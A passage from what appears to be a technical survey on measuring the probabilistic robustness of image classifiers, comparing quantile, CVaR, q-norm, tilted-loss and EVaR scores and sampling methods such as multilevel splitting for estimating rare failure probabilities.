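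Wang and colleagues recommend choosing $P$ by the protection one wants, which is easy enough to do in training. Someone worried about large changes might use a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values far more often than a Gaussian, and someone whose network should ignore orientation might use random rotations. Wang and colleagues found that networks trained on wider noise than they later encountered generally did well. But the rule doesn't help a tester interpret a score computed with a distribution that may be wrong.

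Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, propose a conservative score instead. They take the lowest probability of a correct label over a whole family $\mathcal{P}$ of distributions inside the perturbation set:

$$\inf_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ \Pr_{\delta\sim P}\big[h(x+\delta)=y\big].$$

The aim is to find a lower bound on a network's robustness when perturbations are random but their distribution is unknown. The conservative value is at most the ordinary value for any distribution in the family, and at least the worst-case robustness.

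If the family $\mathcal{P}$ contains every distribution, however, one of them puts all its probability on a single harmful perturbation, and the score equals worst-case robustness. Requiring the distributions to be smoothly spread doesn't help much, because if the harmful perturbations fill some region, however small, such a distribution can lie entirely within that region. The score therefore falls between the average case and the worst case only because of the restrictions the tester puts on $\mathcal{P}$, so the tester still has to choose a family instead of a single distribution.

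In practice, Wang, Zhang and colleagues search among mixtures of 3, 7 or 12 normal distributions. (The "non-parametric" in the title refers to the definition, not to this search.) A small network outputs the weights, centres and spreads of the mixture. The procedure draws a coarse perturbation from the mixture, enlarges it to the size of the image by interpolation, and squeezes it into the per-pixel limit. The network trains for 50 passes through the data to shrink the margin of the classifier, which stays fixed. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the best score of any other. The final score is computed on test images that the classifier gets right without perturbation. It is the share of random draws from the finished mixture that leave the label correct.

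For ResNet18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10 with perturbations limited to 16/255, the score under the learned distribution was 76.29%. It was 97.21% under uniform noise, 95.28% under Gaussian noise and zero under AutoAttack. For all 12 combinations of network and data set, the score under the learned distribution fell between the scores under fixed noise and under attack. The choice among familiar distributions sometimes mattered too. On CIFAR-100, a version of the data set with 100 classes, the older network VGG16 scored 83.48% under uniform noise but 75.44% under Laplace noise, which has heavier tails than Gaussian noise.

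The results for different versions of the search suggest that 76% is not the least one can expect. Across these versions, the noise could depend on the image's correct label, on features of the image, on both, or on neither.

| What the learned noise depends on | ResNet18 score on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.25% |
| Label | 64.88% |
| Image | 84.17% |
| Image and label | 76.27% |

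The noise distributions that may depend on the image include all those that don't, so allowing dependence can't raise the true minimum score. Wang, Zhang and colleagues prove a result of this kind and conclude that stronger dependence consistently lowered the scores. In the table, however, letting the noise depend on the image raised the score by about 11 percentage points, both with and without the label. The search must have missed allowed distributions that were more harmful than those it found.

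Other results support the same conclusion. When the search worked directly on pixels, without the coarse step, label-dependent noise lowered the score to 36.92%. Wang, Zhang and colleagues left this version out of their main experiments because it required a lot of computation and was unstable. On a small subset of CIFAR-10, a search with a single normal distribution lowered the score to 50% after 100 passes and 34% after 500, and the score was still falling.

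A weak search can also distort comparisons between networks. ResNet50, a deeper version of ResNet18, seemed about ten points more robust under the learned noise when each search used features from the network under test. When the search against ResNet50 used ResNet18's features instead, ResNet50's score fell from 86.81% to 80.12%, which removes more than half of its lead. The published scores are best read as upper bounds on an unknown minimum, like accuracies under attack.

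Wang, Zhang and colleagues also report that their score tracks vulnerability to natural corruptions more closely than scores under fixed noise, which often overstate robustness. Yet for 7 of the 12 ordinarily trained networks, motion blur at the mildest level did more damage than the learned noise. ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, had a conservative score of 53.20% but kept only 33.78% of its correct labels under blur. This doesn't contradict the definition, because blur can change a pixel by more than 16/255, and the score is conservative only about perturbations inside the set. It doesn't cover the changes that a camera makes if the tester leaves them out of that set.

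## How do norms and exponential averages move from the mean to the maximum?

A quantile doesn't depend on how large the losses beyond it are, and CVaR uses only the worst fraction of perturbations. Norms and exponential averages include every perturbation and give high losses more weight. To compare them, we can consider a photograph for which a network has a loss of 0.1 on 99.9% of perturbations and 10 on the other 0.1%. If this is cross-entropy loss, the network gives the correct label a probability of about 90% in the first group and less than 0.005% in the second. The mean loss is 0.11 and the maximum is 10.

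### Averaging powers of the loss

Rice and colleagues raise the loss to a power $q$, average over perturbations, and take the $q$-th root:

$$\|\ell\|_q=\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim P}\big[\ell(h(x+\delta),y)^q\big]\Big)^{1/q},\qquad q\ge 1.$$

They compute this q-norm loss for each input and then average over the data. At $q=1$ the power and the root have no effect, so the result is the mean.

Suppose the loss is at least $L$ on a region with probability $\beta$. The average of the $q$-th powers is then at least $\beta L^q$, so the norm is at least $\beta^{1/q}L$. As $q$ grows, $\beta^{1/q}$ approaches 1 for any $\beta$ above zero. The norm cannot exceed the maximum loss, so it approaches it. For the photograph, the 2-norm is 0.33, the 10-norm is 5.0 and the 100-norm is 9.3.

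The smaller the high-loss region, the larger $q$ must be for the norm to approach the maximum. Reaching 90% of the maximum takes a $q$ of about 66 if the region has a probability of 0.1%, and about 200 if it has a probability of one in a billion. Rice and colleagues go up to $q=1000$, where even a region with a probability of $10^{-301}$ would contribute half of its loss to the norm. Random sampling would never find such a region in practice, so estimating the norm requires other methods.

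Papers on adversarial examples also use a norm to measure the size of the perturbation. If $\delta_i$ is the change to the $i$-th pixel value, the $p$-norm of the perturbation is $(\sum_i|\delta_i|^p)^{1/p}$. (This $p$ is unrelated to the local failure probability $p(x)$.) With $p=2$ it is the Euclidean length, and with $p=\infty$ it is the largest change to any pixel, which a limit of 8/255 restricts. The test uses the $p$-norm to limit which perturbations are allowed and the $q$-norm to combine their losses. The usual worst-case test with a per-pixel limit sets both $p$ and $q$ to infinity, which makes them easy to confuse. Rice and colleagues stress that the two are independent, and they also apply the $q$-norm to rotations, crops and flips, for which they set no $p$-norm limit.

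### Averaging exponentials

The tilted loss uses an exponential in place of the power:

$$R_t=\frac1t\log\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim P}\big[e^{t\,\ell(h(x+\delta),y)}\big],\qquad t>0.$$

Decision theory has a longer history with this formula, under the name of entropic risk, which *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (2024) traces to Howard and Matheson in 1972. For small $t$, the tilted loss is approximately the mean plus $t/2$ times the variance of the loss. For large $t$, it approaches the maximum, because a region with loss $L$ and probability $\beta$ guarantees that

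$$R_t\ \ge\ L-\frac{\log(1/\beta)}{t}.$$

The deduction for rarity shrinks as $t$ grows. The bad region begins to dominate roughly when $tL$ exceeds $\log(1/\beta)$, which happens at about $t=0.7$ for the photograph. The photograph's tilted loss rises from 0.36 at $t=0.5$ to 3.14 at $t=1$, 6.55 at $t=2$ and 9.31 at $t=10$.

The tilted loss never falls as $t$ increases. In their paper on probabilistic adversarial training, Zhang and colleagues show that its slope is $1/t^2$ times the KL divergence between $P$ and a tilted version of $P$, which reweights each perturbation in proportion to $e^{t\ell}$. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero if the two are the same and positive otherwise.

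In machine learning, this formula was applied to training examples before it was applied to perturbations. In *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020) average the exponentials over training examples. A positive $t$ makes training concentrate on the examples the model handles worst, and a negative $t$ reduces the influence of outliers such as wrongly labelled images. They left adversarial robustness to future work, and Robey and colleagues later wrote out the version that averages over the perturbations of one input.

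The choice between the two versions can reverse which network looks more robust. Network A errs on 1% of the perturbations around every input, and network B errs on every perturbation around 1% of the inputs. With a loss of 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and $t=5$, tilting over perturbations and then averaging over inputs gives 0.18 for A and 0.01 for B. Averaging over perturbations and then tilting over inputs swaps these values. Only the first version lies between average-case and worst-case robustness, because the second leaves the inner rule unchanged.

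### Supremum and essential supremum

The supremum of the loss is its least upper bound, which equals the maximum whenever some perturbation reaches it. The essential supremum, which is the quantile at a tolerance of zero, doesn't depend on the loss at any set of perturbations with zero probability. Norms and tilted losses approach the essential supremum because they are averages over $P$, which such sets don't affect either.

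Suppose the network also had a loss of 50 at one exact perturbation, and that $P$ were uniform over a continuous set. The supremum would be 50, but the essential supremum would still be 10 because a single point has zero probability. For the same reason, the 50 would not change the result at any value of $q$ or $t$. Robey and colleagues therefore call the essential supremum a weaker adversary, but add that for a rich enough class of classifiers the best achievable value can be the same under both.

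Rice and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming a smooth loss. A smooth loss is continuous, so if it is 50 at one point, it is close to 50 at all nearby points, and those points together have positive probability as long as $P$ covers the whole set. The 0-or-1 loss isn't continuous, but the output scores of ordinary neural networks are. If a wrong label scores strictly higher than the right one at some perturbation, it also scores higher in a small region around that perturbation, so the problem can only arise when the scores are exactly tied.

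With digital images, even ties don't make the essential supremum differ from the supremum if $P$ is uniform. Under a limit of 8/255, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image has at most 17 possible values, so a uniform $P$ gives every perturbation a probability of at least about $10^{-3780}$, and an error at just one of them counts towards the essential supremum. But the q-norm would need a $q$ of more than 80,000 to reach 90% of the loss from that one error, so in practice using a finite $q$ hides far more than using the essential supremum in place of the supremum. The difference between the two suprema becomes serious when $P$ leaves out part of the perturbation set, for example if the set allows rotations of up to 30 degrees but $P$ only draws rotations of up to 10.

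### Entropic value at risk

A tester who would rather state a probability than a value of $t$ can use the entropic value at risk, or EVaR. *Portfolio Optimization with Entropic Value-at-Risk* (2017) credits it to Ahmadi-Javid, who introduced it in 2011 and 2012. The derivation starts from Markov's inequality, which says that a non-negative quantity is at least $c$ times its mean with probability at most $1/c$. Applied to $e^{t\ell}$, this gives the Chernoff bound

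$$\Pr[\ell\ge a]\ \le\ e^{-ta}\,\mathbb{E}[e^{t\ell}]=e^{t(R_t-a)}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\rho$ and solving for $a$ gives $a=R_t+\log(1/\rho)/t$. For each $t$, the loss reaches this value on at most a fraction $\rho$ of perturbations. EVaR is the lowest such value:

$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\rho=\inf_{t>0}\Big\{R_t+\frac{\log(1/\rho)}{t}\Big\}.$$

For the photograph and $\rho=1\%$, $t=1$ gives $3.14+4.61=7.75$. The best choice, $t\approx0.81$, gives 7.51. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024) states that EVaR approaches the mean as $\rho$ goes to 100% and the essential supremum as $\rho$ goes to zero, and is never lower than CVaR.

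Zhang, Zhang and colleagues apply EVaR to perturbations in *PRASS*, a method for training robust networks, and describe it as a very tight upper bound on the quantile. EVaR is the tightest bound that the Chernoff inequality can give, but it can still be far above the quantile. In this example, the 1% quantile is 0.1, CVaR is 1.09 and EVaR is 7.51. Applying Markov's inequality to the square of the loss instead of its exponential gives a bound of 3.32, less than half of EVaR.

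Their main argument for EVaR is that it depends on the whole distribution of losses, while the quantile and CVaR depend only on the tail. *Risk-Averse Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) makes the same criticism of CVaR. This is true, but the rest of the distribution can have a tiny effect on EVaR. If the loss on half of the photograph's perturbations fell from 0.1 to zero, the mean would fall from 0.11 to 0.06 and CVaR wouldn't change. EVaR would fall by only about 0.01, because the exponential gives mild perturbations so little weight.

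It is more useful to compare these measures by imagining an attacker who can replace $P$ with any distribution $Q$ in a limited set. *Risk-Sensitive Motion Planning using Entropic Value-at-Risk* (2020) gives the general rule that measures such as CVaR and EVaR equal the highest average loss over some such set.

Under CVaR, the attacker may make any perturbation up to $1/\rho$ times as likely as it is under $P$. At $\rho=1\%$, this raises the probability of the bad region from 0.1% to 10% and the average loss to 1.09. Under EVaR, the attacker may choose any $Q$ whose KL divergence from $P$ is at most $\log(1/\rho)$. This allows a much larger shift towards a single small region, which raises the bad region's probability to 75%.

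The tilted loss sets no limit on $Q$ but charges for it. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, give the formula

$$R_t=\max_Q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim Q}[\ell]-\frac1t\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\Big\}.$$

At $t=1$, the attacker does best by putting 95% of the probability on the bad region. The average loss is then 9.53, and subtracting the penalty of 6.39 gives the tilted loss of 3.14.

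### Nine measures on one photograph

The table gives every measure for the original photograph and for two variations. In the first variation, the bad region is 1,000 times less probable. In the second, its loss is 100 instead of 10. The worst-of-100 row gives the expected highest loss among 100 random perturbations.

| Measure | Original | Bad region 1,000 times rarer | Bad loss 10 times higher |
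|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1% quantile | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2-norm | 0.33 | 0.10 | 3.16 |
| Worst of 100 | 1.04 | 0.10 | 9.61 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 1.09 | 0.10 | 10.09 |
| Tilted loss, $t=1$ | 3.14 | 0.12 | 93.09 |
| 10-norm | 5.01 | 2.51 | 50.12 |
| EVaR, 1% | 7.51 | 3.88 | 74.86 |
| Maximum | 10 | 10 | 100 |

Of the intermediate measures, only the 10-norm and EVaR still show the bad region clearly when it shrinks to one in a million. CVaR and the worst of 100 draws have almost the same values in all three columns because both multiply the weight of a rare region by about 100.

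The tilted loss is the most sensitive to the size of the bad loss, rising almost thirtyfold when that loss rises tenfold. It is below the 10-norm in the first two columns and well above it in the third, so these measures have no fixed order of strictness. The tilted loss depends on how $t$ times the bad loss compares with the logarithm of the region's rarity.

This also makes the tilted loss sensitive to units. Doubling every loss doubles all the other measures in the table but raises the tilted loss from 3.14 to 13.09. *RASR* (2022), a paper on planning under risk, lists this proportional scaling as a property of CVaR and EVaR but not of entropic risk. Computing cross-entropy with base-2 logarithms instead of natural ones multiplies every loss by 1.44. At $t=1$, the photograph's tilted loss would be 5.21 after conversion back to the original units. A value of $t$ that works for one loss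 therefore can't be used for another without rescaling.

The q-norm scales correctly when the units of loss change, but it depends on where zero is set. Adding 1 to every loss adds 1 to the tilted loss, the quantile, CVaR and EVaR, but only 0.5 to the 10-norm. This dependence matters less for losses with a natural zero, such as cross-entropy.

### Do q and t mean anything?

Robey and colleagues object that training with $q$ and $t$ is difficult and that their values have no clear relationship to the robustness of the resulting classifier, which makes both parameters hard to choose or interpret. The tolerance $\rho$ is easier to interpret because it is the share of perturbations on which the network may fail.

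The parameters $q$ and $t$ determine how much the severity of a failure counts relative to its frequency. When the bad region dominates the q-norm, the norm is about $\beta^{1/q}L$, so doubling the loss there has the same effect as making the region $2^q$ times as probable, which is 4 times at $q=2$ and 1,024 times at $q=10$. For the tilted loss, $t=1$ is a natural reference point if the loss is cross-entropy, because the exponential of the loss is then one divided by the probability the network assigns to the correct label. Halving that probability throughout the bad region has the same effect as making the region twice as probable.

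With a loss of 0 or 1, the q-norm for one input is $p(x)^{1/q}$, where $p(x)$ is the local failure probability. A 10-norm of at most 0.5 is therefore equivalent to a failure probability of at most 1 in 1,024. This equivalence fails when the norm is averaged over inputs. An average 10-norm of 0.5 could come from a network that errs on 1 in 1,024 perturbations around every input, or from one that always errs on half the inputs and never on the rest. Quantile accuracy distinguishes the two networks at any tolerance between 1 in 1,024 and 100%, so Robey and colleagues have a point about scores for whole test sets.

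EVaR partly meets the objection, because its user specifies $\rho$. *Portfolio Construction with Gaussian Mixture Returns and Exponential Utility via Convex Optimization* (2022) observes that minimising EVaR amounts to choosing the risk-aversion parameter, $t$ here, from the specified probability. The resulting bound is easy to understand but may be loose. For the photograph, the bound is that the loss reaches 7.51 on at most 1% of perturbations, while the true figure is 0.1%.

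Robey and colleagues' own experiments also weaken the contrast. They chose $t$ and $q$ for the competing methods by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that performed best. They chose $\rho$ for their own training method the same way, and the candidates included 2, 3 and 4, which are too large to be shares. So $\rho$ has its plain meaning when it is the tolerance in a test, but in training it was another setting to tune.

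The quantile is clear, but it can also rank a network as more robust when its worst loss is much larger. Suppose a second network has a loss of 1 on 5% of the perturbations around the photograph and 0.1 on the rest. Its 1% quantile is 1, ten times that of the first network, so the first network ranks as more robust even though its worst loss is 10. The 2-norm reverses the ranking, at 0.24 for the second network and 0.33 for the first. CVaR is similar for both, at 1.00 for the second and 1.09 for the first.

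Bounding the quantile more tightly doesn't help with this. In their later paper, Li and colleagues propose a tilted value at risk, which is at least the quantile and at most EVaR. Its formula uses the lowest loss that any available model can reach. If that loss is 0.1, the measure is also 0.1 for the first network, so, like the quantile, it doesn't reflect the loss of 10.

How much the size of a failure matters depends on what the loss represents. If a failure is simply a wrong label, a prediction with a cross-entropy loss of 10 is more confident than one with a loss of 5 but no more wrong, so it is reasonable to count failures and ignore their size. If the loss measures damage or money, two networks with the same quantile may have failures of very different severity.

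## How are rare failures measured when random samples almost never hit them?

### The cost of plain sampling

The obvious way to measure a local failure probability $p$ is to draw $n$ random perturbations of an input, run the network on each, and count the errors. If $p$ is much smaller than $1/n$, the count will usually be zero. The chance of a zero count is $(1-p)^n$, which stays above 5% when $p$ is below about $3/n$. A tester who sees no errors can therefore be 95% confident only that $p$ is below about $3/n$.

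Showing that an input fails on fewer than one in a million perturbations takes three million random draws without an error, or 30 billion draws for 10,000 test images. Estimating the failure rate $p$ takes even more. With $n$ draws, the standard error relative to $p$ is about $1/\sqrt{np}$, so reducing it to 10% requires about 100 observed errors, or 100 million draws if the rate is one in a million.

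Small samples are also a problem at mild tolerances. Suppose the tolerance is 1%, and a tester draws 100 perturbations per image and passes any image with at most one error. An image with a true failure probability of 2% should not pass, but it does so with probability

$$0.98^{100}+100\times0.02\times0.98^{99}\approx0.40.$$

An image with a failure probability of 0.5% should pass the test, but it fails the test about 9% of the time. With 10,000 draws and 100 errors allowed, an image with a failure probability of 2% would practically never pass.

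Average-case robustness takes much less computation to estimate. Wang and colleagues explain that a small group of fragile inputs usually contributes most of the average, so even large relative errors on the robust inputs hardly change it. Quantile accuracy is harder to estimate because the tester must decide for each input whether its failure probability is within the tolerance.

### Multilevel splitting

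Importance sampling, a standard remedy for rare events, draws perturbations from a distribution concentrated near the failures and then reweights them to correct for the change. This requires knowing where the failures are. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) describes a search that finds the most likely failure, cuts away the half-space beyond it, and repeats on what is left. Even for an MNIST network with two layers of 20 neurons, the number of such failure points to find was "huge".

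Webb and colleagues avoid importance sampling because it scales poorly with the number of dimensions. They instead adapt multilevel splitting, which dates from a 1951 paper on particle transmission. Their method uses the score $s$ from their definition of failure, where $s$ reaches zero at an error. With their usual settings, the method works as follows.

1. Draw 10,000 perturbations from $P$ and compute the score of each.
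2. Set a level at the score that the top tenth of them reach, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 perturbations again.
4. Move each copy by 1,000 small random steps, rejecting any step that would leave the perturbation set or lower the score below the level. (This is the rule for a uniform $P$. For other distributions, the rejection rule also depends on how likely $P$ makes each step.)
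5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches zero.

The estimate is the product of the shares that survived each round and the share of errors in the final population. If six rounds each keep a tenth of the perturbations, and 30% of the resulting population are errors, the estimate is $0.1^6\times0.3$, or 3 in 10 million. No single round requires estimating a probability much smaller than a tenth. Without the random steps between rounds, the population would soon consist of copies of a few original draws.

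The number of network passes that splitting needs grows with the number of rounds, and so with the logarithm of $1/p$. If its steps produced fully independent samples, splitting would have a relative standard error of about 7% at a failure rate of one in a million, using about 50 million passes, and 10% at one in a trillion, using about 110 million. Plain sampling would need about 190 million and 90 trillion passes for the same accuracy. At a rate of one in a thousand, however, plain sampling needs only about 370,000 passes, while splitting needs 20 million. Webb and colleagues report large speed-ups for common failures too, but they compare splitting with a fixed 10 billion plain draws, far more than common failures require.

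If no failure exists, the level never reaches zero, so the procedure would never end. Webb and colleagues therefore stop it once the running product falls below a chosen minimum and report a probability of zero. In one experiment the minimum was $e^{-250}$, or about $10^{-109}$.

One test of splitting used a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. The network has only six inputs, so exact verification was possible, and it showed that 172 of 500 safety properties could fail. Splitting found failures for all 172 and estimated a failure probability of zero for the other 328. Plain sampling with 10 billion draws missed 8 of the 172. On a network with about two million parameters, trained on CIFAR-100, one splitting estimate took 5 to 15 minutes, compared with about an hour for five million plain draws. The two methods agreed wherever failures were common enough for plain sampling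 to work, but that agreement doesn't test the estimates for much rarer failures, where splitting is most useful.

### A test with a controlled error rate

A tester may only want to know whether $p$ is below some critical value $p_c$. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, adapt splitting to test this. At each step, their procedure, called Last Particle, replaces only the lowest-scoring perturbation with a higher-scoring one. The network fails the test if the lowest score rises above zero within $m$ steps, which means that every perturbation in the population causes an error. Otherwise it passes.

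With $N$ perturbations in the population, each removal lowers the natural logarithm of the remaining probability by $1/N$ on average. For $N=2$ and $p_c=10^{-10}$, reaching $p_c$ takes about 46 removals on average. The test passes a network only after 64 removals, which limits the chance of wrongly passing one with $p\ge p_c$ to 1%. If each replacement takes 40 random steps, the test takes about 2,600 passes through the network. Plain sampling would need 46 billion draws without an error to support the same claim.

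The 1% limit is exact only if each replacement is an independent draw from the region above the current level. Tit and colleagues prove that replacements approach this ideal as the number of steps grows, but they used only 20 or 40 steps in their experiments on real networks.

One of these experiments suggests that the difference matters. Tit and colleagues compared the test with an exact verifier on 225 combinations of network and safety property from the aircraft collision problem. The test passed all 107 cases that the verifier had proved safe, but also 9 of the 112 that the verifier had rejected, even though $p_c$ was $10^{-50}$. They conclude that $p_c$ was still not low enough. This is hard to believe for networks with only five inputs, because under a uniform distribution, a region with a probability of $10^{-50}$ would be about the size of a box whose sides are one ten-billionth of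 the allowed range. More likely, at least some of these errors arose because the two perturbations got stuck in an area with no failures nearby. The test gave the same decisions in ten repeated runs, but it could have got stuck in every run.

The test is practical for large networks. With $p_c=10^{-15}$, it took about 1,200 to 1,500 runs of the ImageNet network ResNet50 per image. Of 100 correctly classified images, 81 passed under uniform noise of up to 0.02 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1), and 59 passed at 0.06. In the linear model with weights in a random direction, however, passing at 0.06 is equivalent to full protection only against changes of less than a quarter of one brightness step.

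### Using the gradient

Splitting and Last Particle treat the network as a black box and move perturbations at random. In thousands of dimensions, a random step rarely raises the score by much. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2023) uses the gradient to propose better steps.

A hard level provides no useful gradient, because a perturbation is either above it or below it. A smooth weight, $e^{-\beta V}$, replaces the level, where $V$ measures how far the score is from an error and is zero once an error occurs. At $\beta=0$, all perturbations count equally. As $\beta$ rises, the population shifts towards the errors, and the estimate is again a product of ratios, one for each increase in $\beta$. The steps combine the gradient with random noise, and a correction keeps them from distorting the distribution.

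The gradient method was compared with Webb and colleagues' code on an MNIST image whose failure probability was about $2.7\times10^{-16}$. Webb and colleagues' method needed at least 500 steps per round to get close to this value, and with fewer steps its estimates were far too low. The gradient method needed about ten steps per round. For one ImageNet photograph and ResNet18, with a failure probability of about 1.1 in 100 million, Webb and colleagues' method returned zero even with large populations and many steps. Both reference values come from long runs of the gradient method, because no independent measurement was available.

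Some of the shortfall in their graphs arises because they average the logarithms of the estimates, which makes a noisy estimator look too low even if its estimates are right on average. But a tester who runs the method once and gets zero still learns nothing about how rare the failure is. Tit and colleagues note that Monte Carlo methods tend to underestimate rare probabilities, because most runs come out low and a few come out very high. This makes a network look safer than it is, as a weak attack does. The gradient method has no counterpart to the 1% limit above, because its theoretical guarantee holds only as the population grows to infinity.

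### Path sampling for the q-norm

Rice and colleagues face a similar difficulty in estimating the q-norm loss at large $q$. They use path sampling, which moves gradually from the ordinary distribution $P$ to one concentrated on high losses. For each $t$ between 0 and $q$, let $P_t$ be the distribution that weights every perturbation by $\ell^t$ as well as by its probability under $P$. Differentiating gives

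$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim P}\big[\ell^t\big]=\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim P_t}\big[\log\ell\big],$$

and integrating from 0 to $q$ gives

$$\log\|\ell\|_q=\frac1q\int_0^q\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim P_t}\big[\log\ell\big]\,dt.$$

The right-hand side is an average of log losses. The procedure therefore raises $t$ in equal steps from 0 to $q$, draws a perturbation from $P_t$ at each step, and takes the geometric mean of the losses.

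The photograph from the previous section has a loss of 0.1 on 99.9% of perturbations and 10 on the rest. $P_t$ puts most of its weight on the low losses when $t$ is below 1.5 and on the high losses when $t$ is above 1.5. For $q=10$, about 15% of the sampled losses are therefore 0.1 and 85% are 10, and their geometric mean is 5.0, which is the 10-norm.

Drawing from $P_t$ is the difficult part. Rice and colleagues use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which gives the perturbation a random momentum, uses the gradient to steer it towards higher losses, and reflects it whenever a pixel reaches its limit. On CIFAR-10, they took 50 samples per image with ten gradient steps each and compared the results with 500 plain draws. Perturbations were uniform, with a limit of 0.03 per pixel.

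| Loss measure | Ordinary training | Training on random perturbations | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path sampling, $q=1$ | 0.453 | 0.405 | 0.733 |
| Path sampling, $q=10$ | 0.841 | 0.546 | 0.734 |
| Path sampling, $q=100$ | 2.718 | 1.490 | 0.743 |
| Path sampling, $q=1000$ | 4.991 | 3.140 | 0.796 |
| Plain sampling, $q=1000$ | 1.216 | 0.756 | 0.761 |
| PGD attack | 18.142 | 14.240 | 1.411 |

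The ordinary network has a lower loss than the adversarially trained one at $q=1$ and a higher loss at $q=10$. The network trained on random perturbations still has a lower loss than the adversarially trained one at $q=10$, but a higher loss by $q=100$. Plain sampling misses this second change and ranks the two networks in the wrong order even at $q=1000$. It estimates a loss of 0.756 for the network trained on random perturbations and 0.761 for the adversarially trained one, while path sampling estimates 3.140 and 0.796.

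Rice and colleagues treat the higher of two estimates as the more accurate. This is reasonable for plain sampling, which underestimates a q-norm on average, but path sampling with a finite number of samples can err in either direction. The ordinary network's estimate at $q=1000$ is also far below its loss under attack, so the sampler may have missed the worst regions.

However, most of that gap is probably real. As a rough model, suppose the loss is proportional to how well a perturbation lines up with the worst one, and that all 3,072 pixel values count equally. The 1000-norm is then about a fifth of the maximum, or 3.6 if the maximum is 18.1. To come close to the maximum, a perturbation has to nearly match the worst one in thousands of pixel values at once. This is so improbable that even $q=1000$ doesn't give such perturbations enough weight to bring the norm near the maximum.

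The measures are much closer together when the perturbation has fewer dimensions. Rice and colleagues also tested random flips, small rotations, changes of scale and crops, which take only a few numbers to describe. They could not use gradients for these changes, so they moved the samples at random. For the ordinary network at $q=1000$, plain sampling gave 3.87 and path sampling gave 4.89, while the average of the highest losses found during sampling was 5.63.

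### Guarantees

If splitting finds an error, the error is real, but the estimated probability could still be wrong. Plain sampling can guarantee more, because the $3/n$ rule holds for any network and any perturbation distribution, as long as the draws are independent. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) introduces PROVERO, a tool based on plain sampling. It draws perturbations until there is enough evidence to decide whether the failure probability is below a threshold. PROVERO doesn't need the network's weights, and Baluta and colleagues report certificates for large networks on which leading verification tools could not reach a conclusion.

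Such a certificate is statistical, so there is a small, controlled chance that the draws were misleading. The number of draws needed is inversely proportional to the threshold, as Tit and colleagues (2021) point out, so the method is practical for a threshold of one in a thousand but not for one in ten billion.

*PROVEN* gives a mathematical proof instead of a statistical conclusion. It builds on worst-case verifiers that enclose a network's margin (the right class's score minus a given wrong class's score) between two linear functions over the whole perturbation set. Let $m$ be the value of the lower function at the original image and $A$ the list of its slopes. A worst-case guarantee under a limit of $\varepsilon$ per pixel requires

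$$m>\varepsilon\,\|A\|_1,$$

where $\|A\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute slopes. If the changes to different pixels are independent and symmetric around zero, Hoeffding's inequality shows that the margin stays positive with probability at least

$$1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{m^2}{2\varepsilon^2\|A\|_2^2}\right),$$

where $\|A\|_2$ is the Euclidean length of $A$. For a probability of 99.99%, it is enough that $m$ is at least $4.3\,\varepsilon\,\|A\|_2$. The formula adds almost no computation to the worst-case check. The 99.99% is a proven minimum share of perturbations under the assumed distribution, although the paper calls it a confidence. It also applies to one wrong class at a time, so covering all nine wrong classes of MNIST would mean adding up nine failure probabilities.

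When a linear function has equal slopes on all 784 pixels of an MNIST image, $\|A\|_1$ is 28 times $\|A\|_2$. If the lower function stayed the same, the 99.99% guarantee would then cover noise about 6.5 times as large as the worst-case guarantee. The measured gains were much smaller, from 1.6% to 78.9%, because the linear functions have to hold over the whole perturbation set and fit the network less closely as the set grows. For one MNIST network, the 99.99% guarantee covered noise of up to 0.0556 per pixel, and lowering the required probability to 5% raised this only to 0.0582.

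The networks were also small by current standards, with two to seven fully connected layers. For the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, allowing exceptions raised the certified limit from 0.00189 to 0.00209 per pixel, both about half a brightness step. Splitting is not restricted to networks this small. On a convolutional MNIST network, Webb and colleagues found that a worst-case certification method ran out of memory at limits of 0.2 and 0.3 per pixel, while splitting still returned estimates.

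## What does testing the worst of k random changes show?

A worst-of-$k$ test fails an input if any of $k$ random perturbations causes an error. An input with a local failure probability of $p$ survives $k$ independent draws with probability $(1-p)^k$, so it fails the test with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

At $k=100$, an input fails the test about 10% of the time if $p$ is 0.1%, 63% of the time if $p$ is 1%, and 99% of the time if $p$ is 5%. So the test measures roughly the worst $1/k$ of perturbations, and it usually misses failures much rarer than that.

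The worst-of-$k$ test is closely related to CVaR. With a loss of 0 or 1, an input that fails with probability $p$ under a random perturbation has a CVaR of $\min\{kp,1\}$ over the worst $1/k$ of perturbations. Its worst-of-$k$ failure rate is between 63% and 100% of that value.

### The average does not settle the result

Network A errs on 1% of the perturbations around every input, while network B errs on all perturbations around 1% of the inputs and none around the rest. They have the same average-case accuracy. At $k=10$, A fails on 9.6% of inputs and B on 1%. At $k=100$, A fails on 63% and B still on 1%.

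If one random change makes a network fail on an input with probability $p$, then at least one of $k$ independent changes does so with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. This failure rate rises more and more slowly as $p$ grows, so among networks with the same average $p$, the one with equal $p$ on every input has the lowest worst-of-$k$ accuracy. Raising the average-case accuracy to the $k$-th power gives this lowest value, and real networks can score far above it.

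A tester can get the results for many values of $k$ from one set of draws. If $c$ of $n$ draws cause errors, the share of all possible selections of $k$ draws that contain no error is

$$\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

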